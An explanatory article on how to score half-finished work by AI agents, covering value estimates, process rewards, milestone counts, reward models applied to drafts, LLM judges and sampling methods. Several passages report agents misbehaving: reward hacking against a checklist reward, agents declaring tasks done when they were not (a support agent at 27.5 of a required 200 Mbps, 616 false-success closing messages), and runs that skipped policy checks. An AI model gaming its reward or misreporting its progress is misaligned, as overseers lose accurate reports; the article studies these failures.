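# How to score unfinished work whose final quality is uncertain

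## What a score for unfinished work is for, and what it can measure

Scoring unfinished work means putting a number on it before anyone knows how it will turn out. A chess player does this when judging a position in mid-game, and so does a funder who ranks research proposals. The problem has become routine in artificial intelligence because of agents, which are programs that use a language model to read files, run commands and choose each next step based on the results. An agent often takes dozens of steps before there is anything finished to test, and whoever is paying for the run may want a score before then, say at step 40.

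Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. A reward may arrive long after the decisions that earned it, so it is hard to tell which ones deserve the credit. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes value functions, which estimate future reward, as a way to judge an action before the delayed reward arrives. A score for half a proof or half a program can also estimate future reward, or it can measure something quite different, such as how neat the work looks so far.

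The *evaluator* is the person, prompted language model or trained model that gives the score. The *prefix* is the record of the work up to the moment of scoring, and a *continuation* is one way of finishing the work from that prefix. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next step, and following it produces a continuation. The *outcome* is the quality of the finished work, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a coding agent, the outcome is usually 1 if the final code passes the project's tests.

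### Three half-finished attempts

In an invented example, three runs of one coding agent are partway through fixing the same bug, with the same budget left. The evaluator has a checklist of ten things a finished fix should include. The evaluator has also resumed the agent several times from the point each run has reached, let it run to the end, and counted how many of these continuations produced a working fix.

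| Attempt | State of the work | Checklist items done | Trial continuations | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tidy; rests on a wrong diagnosis of the bug | 8 of 10 | 16 | 3 |
| B | Messy; has the right diagnosis | 3 of 10 | 16 | 10 |
| C | Takes an unusual route | 2 of 10 | 4 | 3 |

The table shows which diagnosis is right, but the evaluator does not know this. Someone reading attempt A's record sees clean code and eight ticks. Real runs also go wrong in this way. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the symptom of a failure, such as an error message or a failing test, from its cause, which is typically something like a wrong diagnosis the agent adopted earlier. The record may show no sign of the mistake when the agent makes it.

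### Four uses

**Choosing which attempt to continue.** An evaluator with three open attempts and money to continue only one has to choose between them. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a coding agent that saves its intermediate states as branches of a tree so that it can return to an earlier version of the code, and points out that the tree does not determine which branch to work on next. *KARL* (2026) automates the choice with a small model that predicts success from any partial run. At each step, the system generates two candidate continuations and continues from the one with the higher prediction. Only the order of the scores matters for this choice, so an evaluator who overrates all three attempts by the same amount still picks the same one.

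**Stopping or restarting a run.** Ranking existing runs is not enough for this decision, because the alternative is a run that hasn't started yet. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has used 20,000 of its 75,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and that a monitor gives a low chance of success. Restarting throws away everything the agent has learnt about the code and leaves the new attempt 55,000 tokens. The sensible rule, which Shen and colleagues state formally, is to restart when a fresh run with the remaining budget has a better chance of success than the current one. For example, a run with a 30% chance is worth keeping if a fresh one would have 20%.

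Stopping a run and restarting it is often worse than it looks. When Srinivasan and colleagues replayed stopping rules on recorded runs, letting the runs continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens on average in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and threshold they tried. Those restarts were from scratch, though. Their paper cites *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), where retries that kept the abandoned run's code edits raised one model's share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while retries from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

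A cheaper option is to abandon a run without replacing it. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small monitor to do this. Compared with finishing every task, it lowered the cost per surviving success by 4.5% on one set of coding tasks while keeping 99% of the successful runs, and by up to 31% on a costlier set. An agent can also stop because its fix is already correct. *Termination Lag* (2026) measures how much stopping at that point could save, and cites work by Kim and colleagues in which an agent's later edits destroyed a correct fix written mid-run.

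**Rewarding an agent in training** with a score changes the behaviour being scored. Training makes the agent do more of whatever scores well, including things that score well by accident. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score through behaviour the designer did not want. If the ten-item checklist in the invented example were the reward, an agent could learn to produce attempts like A, which tick many items but build on whatever diagnosis came first. A scoring error that would lead a human reader to make one bad choice can teach an agent a habit.

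A score can report how far the work has got, which a customer or the software that runs the agent may want to know. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) note in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* that many agent frameworks use the model's own signals to help decide whether to continue or stop. In one telephone-support task, the goal was a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 but declared the job done, and the software stopped.

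They also asked models to label each message with the task's current stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labeled over 90% of checkpoints correctly before acting, but fewer than 12% in mid-task. After the researchers stripped a formatting wrapper from GPT-6 Astra's replies, it labeled every mid-task checkpoint correctly, but only 48% of those after completion.

A stage report of this kind describes what the agent claims to have done, and it can be accurate even if the run later fails. Wang and colleagues also found the reverse, a successful run whose mid-task reports were all wrong. "Eight of ten items done" is a true report on attempt A but a poor forecast.

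One score often has to serve several of these uses. *ProgressCompass* (2026), which deals with robots and other agents that act in a physical setting, describes models that score how far a task has progressed. These scores then serve as training rewards, checks and monitors. The paper also supports scoring the whole prefix rather than a snapshot, because in long tasks the current camera frame can look the same at quite different stages. Five models' errors fell by 77–82% when the researchers supplied the right context.

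### Value, action value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has exact definitions for the forward-looking quantities. Write *h* for the prefix, *π* for the policy, *b* for the remaining budget and *Y* for the outcome. The **state value** is

V(h) = E[ Y | h, π, b ]

where E stands for the average. In words, V is the average outcome over the continuations that this policy produces from this prefix with this much budget left. If the outcome is 1 or 0, the average is simply the probability of success, and Shen and colleagues define their "prefix value" that way. Textbooks such as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define V through the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones may count for less. When the only reward comes at the end and carries full weight, the return is just the outcome. *Expected final value* is a plain name for V.

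The **action value** fixes the next step and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q(h, a) = E[ Y | h, next step a, then π, b ]

V is the average of Q over the steps the agent might take next, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The **advantage** is the difference between the two:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Schulman and colleagues say the advantage measures whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time from some prefix, but 70% of the time when its next step is to reproduce the bug, that step has an advantage of 0.2. Since V is an average of Q, the advantages of the possible next steps average to zero, so a step can have a positive advantage only if the agent might have taken a worse one.

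Value describes a position, while advantage is the change in expected final value that one step causes. A step that raises the chance of success from 5% to 15% is a good one, even though success is still unlikely. In the strict sense, *progress* means advantage. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word this way, and calls the action value "promise". In its example, an agent must log in before it can post a comment on a web page. Going to the login page takes the agent away from its target, but it cannot post without that step.

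If the environment responds predictably to each step, the advantage of a step equals the value after it minus the value before it. These differences add up to the total change in value over the run. A run that starts with a 60% chance of success and ends in failure therefore loses 0.6 in total, either at one step or over several. Shen and colleagues use this to divide the responsibility for a failure among the run's steps. A step that raises the value gets a negative share, which marks a partial recovery.

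V depends on the policy of the agent that will finish the work and on its remaining budget, as well as on the prefix. A stronger agent might notice attempt A's wrong diagnosis and rescue the work. The present agent, with only two steps left, might fail to finish attempt B. A value is therefore incomplete without a stated policy and budget, and an evaluator who imagines how an expert would finish the work is estimating V for the expert instead of the present agent.

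### Outcome reward and process reward

An *outcome reward* is one number for the finished work, while a *process reward* is a number for each step or prefix. A *process reward model* is a model trained to supply process rewards. Outcome rewards are simple when a test can check the result, but they are sparse because sixty steps of work may receive a single 1 or 0. As Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), they can also reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Process rewards give more guidance, but researchers disagree about what they should measure. Gadetsky and colleagues score whether each step is correct, and note that other authors use the same term for the chance that a partial solution ends in a correct answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses that second definition, which is a state value. *Rewarding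 Progress* (2024) argues that process rewards should measure advantage instead. Step correctness suits mathematical proofs, but it suits agents less well because, as Xi and colleagues observe, an agent that clicks the wrong button can often press "back" and lose almost nothing.

### Three candidate scores

*Apparent quality* is how good the prefix looks by itself, with no forecast of how anyone will finish it. A checklist or a reader's overall impression can measure it. It takes little effort to measure and requires no assumption about the agent, but it may not match the quality of the finished work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out research ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model, spending an average of 103 hours each. Before the work began, reviewers tried to predict the ideas' effectiveness from the written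 ideas alone. On a ten-point scale, they gave the AI ideas 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. After the work was done, other reviewers gave the AI projects 4.13 and the human projects 4.78. With so few projects, the final lead for the human ideas could be chance, but the much larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant.

The evaluator can't observe the *expected final value*, V, directly and has to estimate it, for instance from the share of trial continuations that succeed.

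The remaining candidate is *expected final value less an uncertainty penalty*, an amount the evaluator subtracts because the estimate may be wrong. This penalty is separate from the risk that the work will fail, which V already includes. If 500 of 1,000 continuations from a prefix succeed, the outcome is very uncertain but the prefix's value is well known, so it deserves almost no penalty. If one of two continuations succeeds, the estimate is the same but rests on far less evidence, so the penalty should be larger.

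In the invented example, each of the three scores ranks a different option first. A ranks first on apparent quality because it has by far the most ticks. C ranks first on expected final value, estimated from the trial continuations. But C's estimate rests on four trials, and a large enough penalty for such thin evidence puts B first.

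## Scoring the work by how good it looks now

Three common ways to score apparent quality are to mark each step correct or incorrect, to count the milestones reached, and to give the draft to a scorer built for finished work.

### Marking each step correct or incorrect

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tried this method on grade-school mathematics problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and marked the first step where the model made a major mistake. Steps before that one counted as correct, and the rest counted as incorrect. The researchers trained a process reward model on the 9,856 step labels, from 1,560 solutions, that remained after cleaning.

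*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts every step after the first error as incorrect. It follows the reasoning of another early work on step labels, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), that later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself. The label therefore applies to the prefix, meaning all the steps so far. A prefix is correct if it contains no logical error, so every longer prefix that extends an incorrect one is also incorrect.

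Under that rule, an agent's record stays incorrect to the end even if the agent recovers from its mistake. Jia and colleagues handle self-correction separately from their main analysis. They also object to scoring a step by the success of sampled continuations, because that score depends on what comes later and makes the actual error hard to find. This objection is fair for locating a mistake but matters much less for choosing which attempt to continue.

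Step labels can also depend on whether the work can still succeed. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. Annotators could apply the second condition because they had the reference solution. Someone reading an unfinished bug fix has no reference solution, and may mark a wrong diagnosis and all the tidy code built on it as correct.

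Step labels did little to improve final answers. When a reward model helped to choose among 96 solutions, the final-answer error rate was 14.1% with step labels and 14.8% with labels based only on the final answer. Among the solutions with right answers, 3.5% and 4.4% respectively contained a wrong step, a difference well within the noise. The predictions of the reward model trained on final answers matched the step labels more closely than the final-answer labels, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset. The difference in wrong steps was larger where training had rewarded right answers directly. In one such model, 12.4% of the solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% for a model trained against the step labels.

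Length also distorts these scores. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being right, a five-step prefix has a 90% chance of being free of error and a 40-step prefix only 45% (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). Scoring runs by this chance therefore puts those that have barely started ahead of longer ones. Averaging over the steps removes the bias but lets an agent raise its score by adding trivial correct steps, which becomes a serious problem once the score is used as a training reward.

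### Counting milestones

A milestone is an intermediate result that the evaluator names in advance, such as "the agent has reproduced the bug". The score is a weighted count:

M(h) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

where mᵢ is 1 if the work has reached milestone i and 0 if it hasn't, and the weights add up to 1. With ten equal weights, the three attempts at the bug fix score 0.8 (A), 0.3 (B) and 0.2 (C). Anyone can see where such a score comes from, and if each milestone has its own test, there is little to argue about.

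A count scores each item separately, but the outcome often requires all of them. Suppose a fix works only if all ten items are done. Attempt A has two items left and a 40% chance of completing each, while attempt B has seven left and a 95% chance of completing each. If these chances are independent, A succeeds 16% of the time and B about 70%, even though A has the higher count. The count leaves out how hard the remaining items are, and agents tend to do the easy ones first.

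A list of milestones also assumes that the work will follow a particular route. Attempt C may score 0.2 because it has achieved little, or because its unusual route passes few of the milestones the evaluator thought of. A later edit can also break something that worked, so the evaluator has to retest the earlier milestones each time. Weights can help with some of this. If everything else depends on the diagnosis, the diagnosis can carry half the score, or the later milestones can count only after a test has confirmed the diagnosis.

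### Giving a draft to a scorer of finished work

The third method looks the most convenient, because scorers of finished work already exist. A *reward model* is a model trained to score answers as people would. Its training data usually consist of pairs of complete texts, with a note of which one a person preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers text y₁ to text y₂ is

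P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where r is the score. Training makes −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) as small as possible. Only complete texts enter this formula.

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give a prefix any score. The proof treats a text's score as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training constrains the totals for complete texts, but there are infinitely many ways to divide a total among the tokens, and a prefix's score depends on the division.

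In this invented example, a person preferred text 1 to text 2, and three reward models score both texts when they are one third written, two thirds written and complete.

| Reward model | Text 1: ⅓ | ⅔ | Complete | Text 2: ⅓ | ⅔ | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | −3 | −5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

R1, R2 and R3 all predict that people prefer text 1 with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so they have the same training loss and we can't use the data to choose between them. Yet R1 would be a useful guide to drafts, R2 is useless until the text is complete, and R3 gives the wrong draft the higher score at both earlier points. Rashid and colleagues use a pattern like R2's as their example. Steering a text generator with such a score would not change what it writes until the last token.

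Something like R2 can occur in practice. Jia and colleagues tried to train a step scorer from final-answer labels, using the highest error probability among a solution's prefixes to judge the whole solution. The scorer soon gave meaningful predictions only for the complete solution and a trivial value for every earlier prefix.

The theorem concerns what training permits, but real reward models need not behave like R3. A neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores, and a prefix often resembles a short complete text. Rashid and colleagues ran a small test on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs at each of three lengths and left the rest whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's preferences matched theirs on 80% of the complete pairs but only 43–50% of the cut ones, no better than chance. With about ten pairs at each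 length, the gap could easily be luck.

The larger experiments are better evidence. When a generator was steered with a reward model that had also trained on prefixes, its summaries averaged 2.06 when scored by a separate reward model. They averaged 1.57 when the generator was steered with a full-text reward model and picked words in the same way. On a dialogue task, the improvement was not statistically significant.

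In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, by contrast, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) found that the score of a partial answer can predict the score of the complete one. They split answers to 50 prompts into blocks of 32 tokens and scored the growing prefix with a reward model for general human preferences. The correlation between the prefix's score and the complete answer's score was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three.

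These numbers are less reassuring than they look. The answers had at most four blocks, so the first three make up most of the text. The same reward model also gave both scores, so the correlation measures how well its early scores predict its own final scores. A model that consistently gave high scores to confident nonsense would show an equally strong correlation. Some of the correlation may also come from the prompts, if certain prompts get high scores whatever the answer. An evaluator choosing between drafts for one prompt needs the correlation among answers to that prompt.

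Quamar and colleagues' results from using the scores are more convincing, because a different model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. At each block they generated several candidates and kept the one with the best prefix score, using most of their budget on the early blocks. On prompts that test for harmful answers, this beat picking the best of 30 complete answers for all eight language models they tried. With Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the chosen answers beat the model's ordinary ones 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the best of 30. Early scores are evidently informative here, perhaps because the opening of an answer often determines whether it will be harmful.

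Results for mathematics are mixed. Quamar and colleagues found that block-by-block choice also performed best for seven of the eight models on grade-school problems, but they used a scorer trained to find errors in individual steps. Uesato and colleagues had found, on the same set of problems, that choosing after each step raised final-answer errors by 1–2% compared with choosing among complete solutions.

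A reward model seems to score unfinished text more reliably when the text is cut at a natural break. A language model's uncertainty about the next token is usually low in the middle of a thought and higher at the start of a new one. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore end a segment when this uncertainty passes a threshold. At these breaks, an ordinary full-text reward model was nearly as accurate as on complete answers, and its scores correlated better with the final score than they did at fixed-length cuts. This fits with the theorem, since a prefix that ends on a finished thought looks more like the reward model's training texts than one that stops mid-sentence. Li and colleagues also suggest that a reward model approximates the state value V at these breaks, but their evidence is again a correlation with the same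 model's later score.

They also found that longer prefixes tend to score higher, the opposite of the bias in step labels. An evaluator using a full-text scorer on drafts should therefore compare drafts of similar length that stop at natural breaks. For a coding agent, a natural break might be the end of an edit and its test run.

Training the reward model on prefixes removes the arbitrariness but changes what the score measures. In the method of Rashid and colleagues, each prefix is labeled with the verdict on its complete text, so a high score is a forecast that texts with this beginning tend to win. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one beginning leads with equal chance to a text worth 6 or a text worth −6, while another always leads to a text worth 4. Averaging gives the beginnings scores of 0 and 4, although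 the best text starts with the first. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes scoring a prefix by its best possible completion. That makes sense for someone who can search through the completions, but someone who will get a single continuation from the present generator should prefer the beginning that always leads to a 4.

### What judges mistake for success

Another ready-made scorer is a language model prompted to judge, from the record, whether the agent has done the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested such judges on *false success*, where an agent reports that it has finished but the database shows otherwise. The main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. A program compared each final database with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. In 616 of these, the agent claimed success in its closing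 message.

Five language models then judged a sample of about 300 runs, each under five different prompts. Advani reports their performance as AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Supplying the full task specification didn't improve on that. With a checklist, the same model scored 0.58, the same as with no help. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

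Confident wording misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when a run ended with a claim of success than when it ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened in the run.

In a second set of tasks, coding agents operated simulated apps for things like shopping and payments, and the judges saw only the list of commands. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this proves little because all the runs being compared had failed, whether the agent claimed success or admitted failure. A judge that correctly rated every run incomplete would also score about 0.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37, and 0.27 when the prompt pointed out that commands that only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that it tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the honest failures. Advani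 concludes that the judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of completion, whether or not any action had changed anything.

The record did contain better clues. Simple classifiers trained on runs with known outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the customer-service tasks and 0.95 on the app tasks, all absent from their training data. In the app tasks, one of the strongest signs of false success was repeatedly reading data without writing any. But when a classifier trained on airline tasks was applied to retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69.

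All of these runs were finished, so the judges had all the evidence they would ever get. A judge of an unfinished run has less evidence, and an agent that takes forty steps without making progress will still have produced a long list of actions. This is a good reason to confirm milestones by testing the code or querying the database instead of reading the agent's account.

### Research ideas before and after the work

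A research idea is work at about its earliest stage. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, AI ideas lost their lead over human ideas in effectiveness once researchers carried them out, and the other scores moved in the same direction. The table gives the averages on a ten-point scale.

| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
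| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The fall in novelty scores is the odd one, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. Different people reviewed the finished projects and may have been stricter, but then the human ideas' novelty scores should have fallen too. It seems more likely that the first reviewers misjudged novelty, even though they didn't need to see the finished projects to judge it.

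Poor execution doesn't explain the difference. Si and colleagues assigned researchers ideas at random from their preferred topics, and reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to details of the experiments. One kind of change did hurt the AI ideas. Six of them included plans for evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had called the native-speaker analysis a possible major contribution. But the difference remained after Si and colleagues removed all six ideas from the comparison.

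A better explanation is that reviewers of the bare ideas gave scores closer to each idea's value if it succeeded than to its expected value. They often wrote in their reviews that the work would be exciting *if* the experiments succeeded, and they rarely mentioned weak baselines or high computing costs, which became obvious once there were results to read. An idea worth 8 if it works and 2 if it doesn't, with a one-in-four chance of working, has an expected value of 3.5, but a reviewer who assumes success gives it an 8.

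In most cases, scores given before the work was done correlated only weakly with scores given afterward, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rank ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. The sample was only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, all about prompting language models, so other fields may differ.

### When apparent quality is the right measure

Sometimes the evaluator needs to know how good the work is now. The clearest case is work that may stop at any moment and be used as it stands, such as a translation that a client will print tonight or a report due in an hour. With no budget left, V is the quality of the prefix, which is the same as apparent quality if that is measured carefully. Apparent quality is also the right measure for deciding whether to accept the current version or pay for more work, although that decision needs a forecast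 as well.

Apparent quality also matters when each step has to be acceptable in itself. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a right answer with a muddled explanation may confuse a student more than it helps. An agent that issues refunds or deletes files can do harm that no later success will repair. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the steps were good. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27–78% of the reported successes on a customer-service benchmark involved a breach of procedure, such as a skipped policy check. For work like this, an evaluator can sensibly use step labels to reject any run with an unacceptable step, then rank the rest by expected final value.

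Finally, a forecast may be impossible because nobody knows who will finish the work, or because a single trial takes a hundred hours, as it did for the research ideas. An evaluator can then report the score as apparent quality rather than as a probability of success, which nobody knows enough to estimate.

None of these conditions holds for attempts A, B and C. A partial bug fix isn't usable, so if all three runs stopped now, each would probably fail the project's tests and score 0. The agent is editing a copy of the code and can undo its edits. The evaluator also has trial continuations to base a forecast on. So the fact that A looks best now is not a reason to continue it.

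If the ten checklist items were instead separate bugs, and each repair helped users by itself, A's eight working repairs would be worth more today than B's three. A would then deserve its first place if the work had to stop.

If the evaluator had no trial continuations for the original bug, it could judge only by appearance, but some parts of that appearance would deserve more attention than others. Eight ticks are weak evidence if they all depend on one untested diagnosis. The diagnosis is a claim about the current code, so the evaluator can often test it directly, for example by changing the suspected line and seeing whether the bug goes away. One such test could move A from first place to last without any forecast.

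## Estimating how the work will turn out

The evaluator resumed attempts A, B and C several times and counted the working fixes. This is *Monte Carlo estimation*, which means estimating an average by random sampling. The main alternative, *temporal-difference learning*, uses changes in the estimates during a run. Both methods estimate the expected final value V, but they make different kinds of errors.

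### Monte Carlo estimation

The procedure needs a *finisher*, meaning whoever or whatever completes the work in the trials.

1. Restore the work to exactly the state it had at the prefix.
2. Let the finisher continue until it is done or the budget runs out.
3. Record the outcome, 1 or 0.
4. Repeat this N times from the same starting point and count the successes, K.
5. Report K/N.

Restoring the work is trivial when it consists only of text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) points out that feeding the unfinished text back to the language model is enough. A coding agent also needs its files and running programs restored to their earlier state.

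K/N is *unbiased*. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, the results would average out to V for that finisher and budget, even with N = 1. The trouble is variance, because a single result may land far from V. The usual measure of this is the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N ), with p = K/N

| Attempt | K/N | Estimate of V | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/16 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
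| B | 10/16 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| C | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

B leads A by 0.44. The standard error of that difference is 0.16 (the square root of the sum of the two squared errors), so the lead is almost three standard errors and probably real. C leads B by only 0.125, with a standard error of 0.25, which is very little evidence that C is better. Halving a standard error takes four times as many continuations, so if the true values were 0.75 and 0.63, the evaluator would need about 108 continuations of each attempt before the gap reached two standard errors.

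The formula also fails when all the continuations succeed or all fail. If all four of C's had succeeded, it would give a standard error of zero, even though four trials are too few to be certain of the success rate.

Advantages are harder to estimate than values because each is the difference between two estimates. If eight continuations are run from before a step and eight from after it, and the chance of success is near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 25 percentage points. Eight continuations can therefore reveal a step that ruins the work, but not one that lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems changed the chance of success little or not at all.

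### Temporal-difference learning

A forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday raises this to 75%. The obvious way to learn from the week is to wait for Saturday and compare each forecast with the weather. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, proposed comparing each forecast with the next one instead. Tuesday's forecast rests on more information, so the forecaster can already raise the estimate for days like Monday. For unfinished work with a single outcome at the end, the rule is

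V(hₜ) ← V(hₜ) + α [ V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ) ]

where hₜ is the prefix after t steps and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. With α = 0.2, Monday's 50% becomes 55%. At the last step, the actual outcome takes the place of V(hₜ₊₁). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses the standard name *bootstrapping* for learning one estimate from another, and notes that the evaluator can do it at every step, without waiting for the run to end.

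Learning from a later estimate can be more accurate than learning from the final outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. Long experience has shown that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and then happens to win. Suppose the new position's estimated chance of winning starts at 50% and the learning rate α is 0.5. Learning from the outcome moves the estimate to 75%, while learning from the next position moves it to 30%. If the new position usually leads to the bad one, its true chance of winning is near 10%, so the win was luck and 30% is the closer estimate.

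*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) attributes the method's gain in accuracy to pooling data. For example, suppose a company tests 100 web page designs that lead to the same checkout. It shows each design to 1,000 people, of whom 5% click through, and 10% of those buy. A direct estimate for one design would rest on about five sales. Temporal-difference learning instead multiplies the design's own click rate by the checkout's purchase rate, estimated from all 5,000 people who reached it. In a simulated process of 120 steps, pooling cut the mean squared error of a value estimate to about a fifth. For the difference between two values, which is what advantage estimates measure, the error was up to 100 times smaller.

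The shared purchase rate introduces bias if some designs attract people who click out of curiosity and never buy. The rate is then wrong for those designs, and showing the pages to more people won't correct it. Sutton gives the same warning with a version of the game in which a player who reaches the bad position from the new one always wins. For coding agents, the danger is that two runs look alike at step 40 although one damaged a configuration file at step 12.

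An evaluator could avoid this by treating the complete record as the state, since the record includes step 12. But then two runs hardly ever pass through the same state, and Cheikhi and Russo note that the benefit can vanish when the description is that detailed. In practice, a neural network predicts V from the record and gives similar records similar values, which brings back some of the pooling and some of the bias.

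Sutton's version also allows methods in between, using a setting, λ, that runs from 0 (learn only from the next estimate) to 1 (learn only from the outcome). He tested it on predicting which end of a line a random walk would reach. When the learner trained on ten walks repeatedly until its estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and λ = 1 the largest. When it trained on each walk only once, a λ of about 0.3 was best, because pure temporal-difference learning (λ = 0) carries information about the outcome back only one step at a time.

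Learned estimates have done less well with language models. Kazemnejad and colleagues examined the value networks that a standard training method uses to predict V for partial solutions in mathematics. The predictions were biased, and the networks ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. These networks had learned from final outcomes, so bootstrapping was not the cause. A network can fail to learn its target, whatever that target is. *TPPO* (2026) likewise uses sampled continuations to estimate the values its network should predict, which is a sensible check on any learned scorer.

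Sampling is the better choice for comparing three attempts. Sampling at every step of thousands of runs would take too much compute, so someone who has to score all those steps will probably train a model instead, using sampled values for some prefixes as training labels or to check the model's estimates.

### Soft labels and hard labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023), an influential paper on process reward models, used sampled continuations to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human annotators. It describes two kinds of label:

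soft label = K/N

hard label = 1 if K ≥ 1, otherwise 0

The soft label is the Monte Carlo estimate, the fraction of sampled continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If each of N continuations succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which rises quickly with N.

| True chance of success, p | Chance of a hard label of 1: N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
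|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

The hard label is badly inflated as a forecast. A prefix that fails four times in five will almost certainly get a label of 1 if the evaluator tries it 16 times. Attempts A, B and C all have a hard label of 1, so the label doesn't help in choosing between them. The inflation also grows with the number of tries, so a prefix can get a better label just because someone tested it more.

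Yet Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that hard labels trained better scorers. They sampled eight continuations per step for 3 million training examples. The two kinds of label performed about equally on the raw data, but hard labels were clearly ahead after the researchers removed doubtful examples. Results also got worse the more successes they required before calling a step correct.

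The labels were meant to show whether each step was correct. A correct first step on a very hard problem may lead to the right answer only one time in eight. Its soft label of 0.125 is a fair forecast but wrongly suggests that the step is bad, while its hard label of 1 correctly marks the step as right but is a misleading forecast. An evaluator who wants a forecast should keep the soft label, K/N, and record N with it.

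Forecasts also combine differently from verdicts on individual steps. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying the scores gives a reasonable score for the whole solution. If the scores are instead estimates of V, they might rise through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 1.0 as a solution nears its correct end. Their product is about 0.32, which is far too low for a finished, correct solution. The last estimate already takes the earlier steps into account. Zhang and colleagues found that, for scorers trained on sampled continuations, choosing by the last score gave better solutions than choosing by the product or the minimum.

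### Right answers from wrong steps

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. If a language model makes the same mistake partway through a longer problem, its continuations may all reach the correct answer, and the invalid step then gets a perfect label, whether soft or hard.

To check how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues had people read a sample of solutions with correct final answers, all written by one small mathematics model. A substantial share contained a wrong step, especially on harder problems. They then trained the same model on different labels and tested whether it could find the first error in a solution. They measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model both finds the errors in faulty solutions and passes the sound ones.

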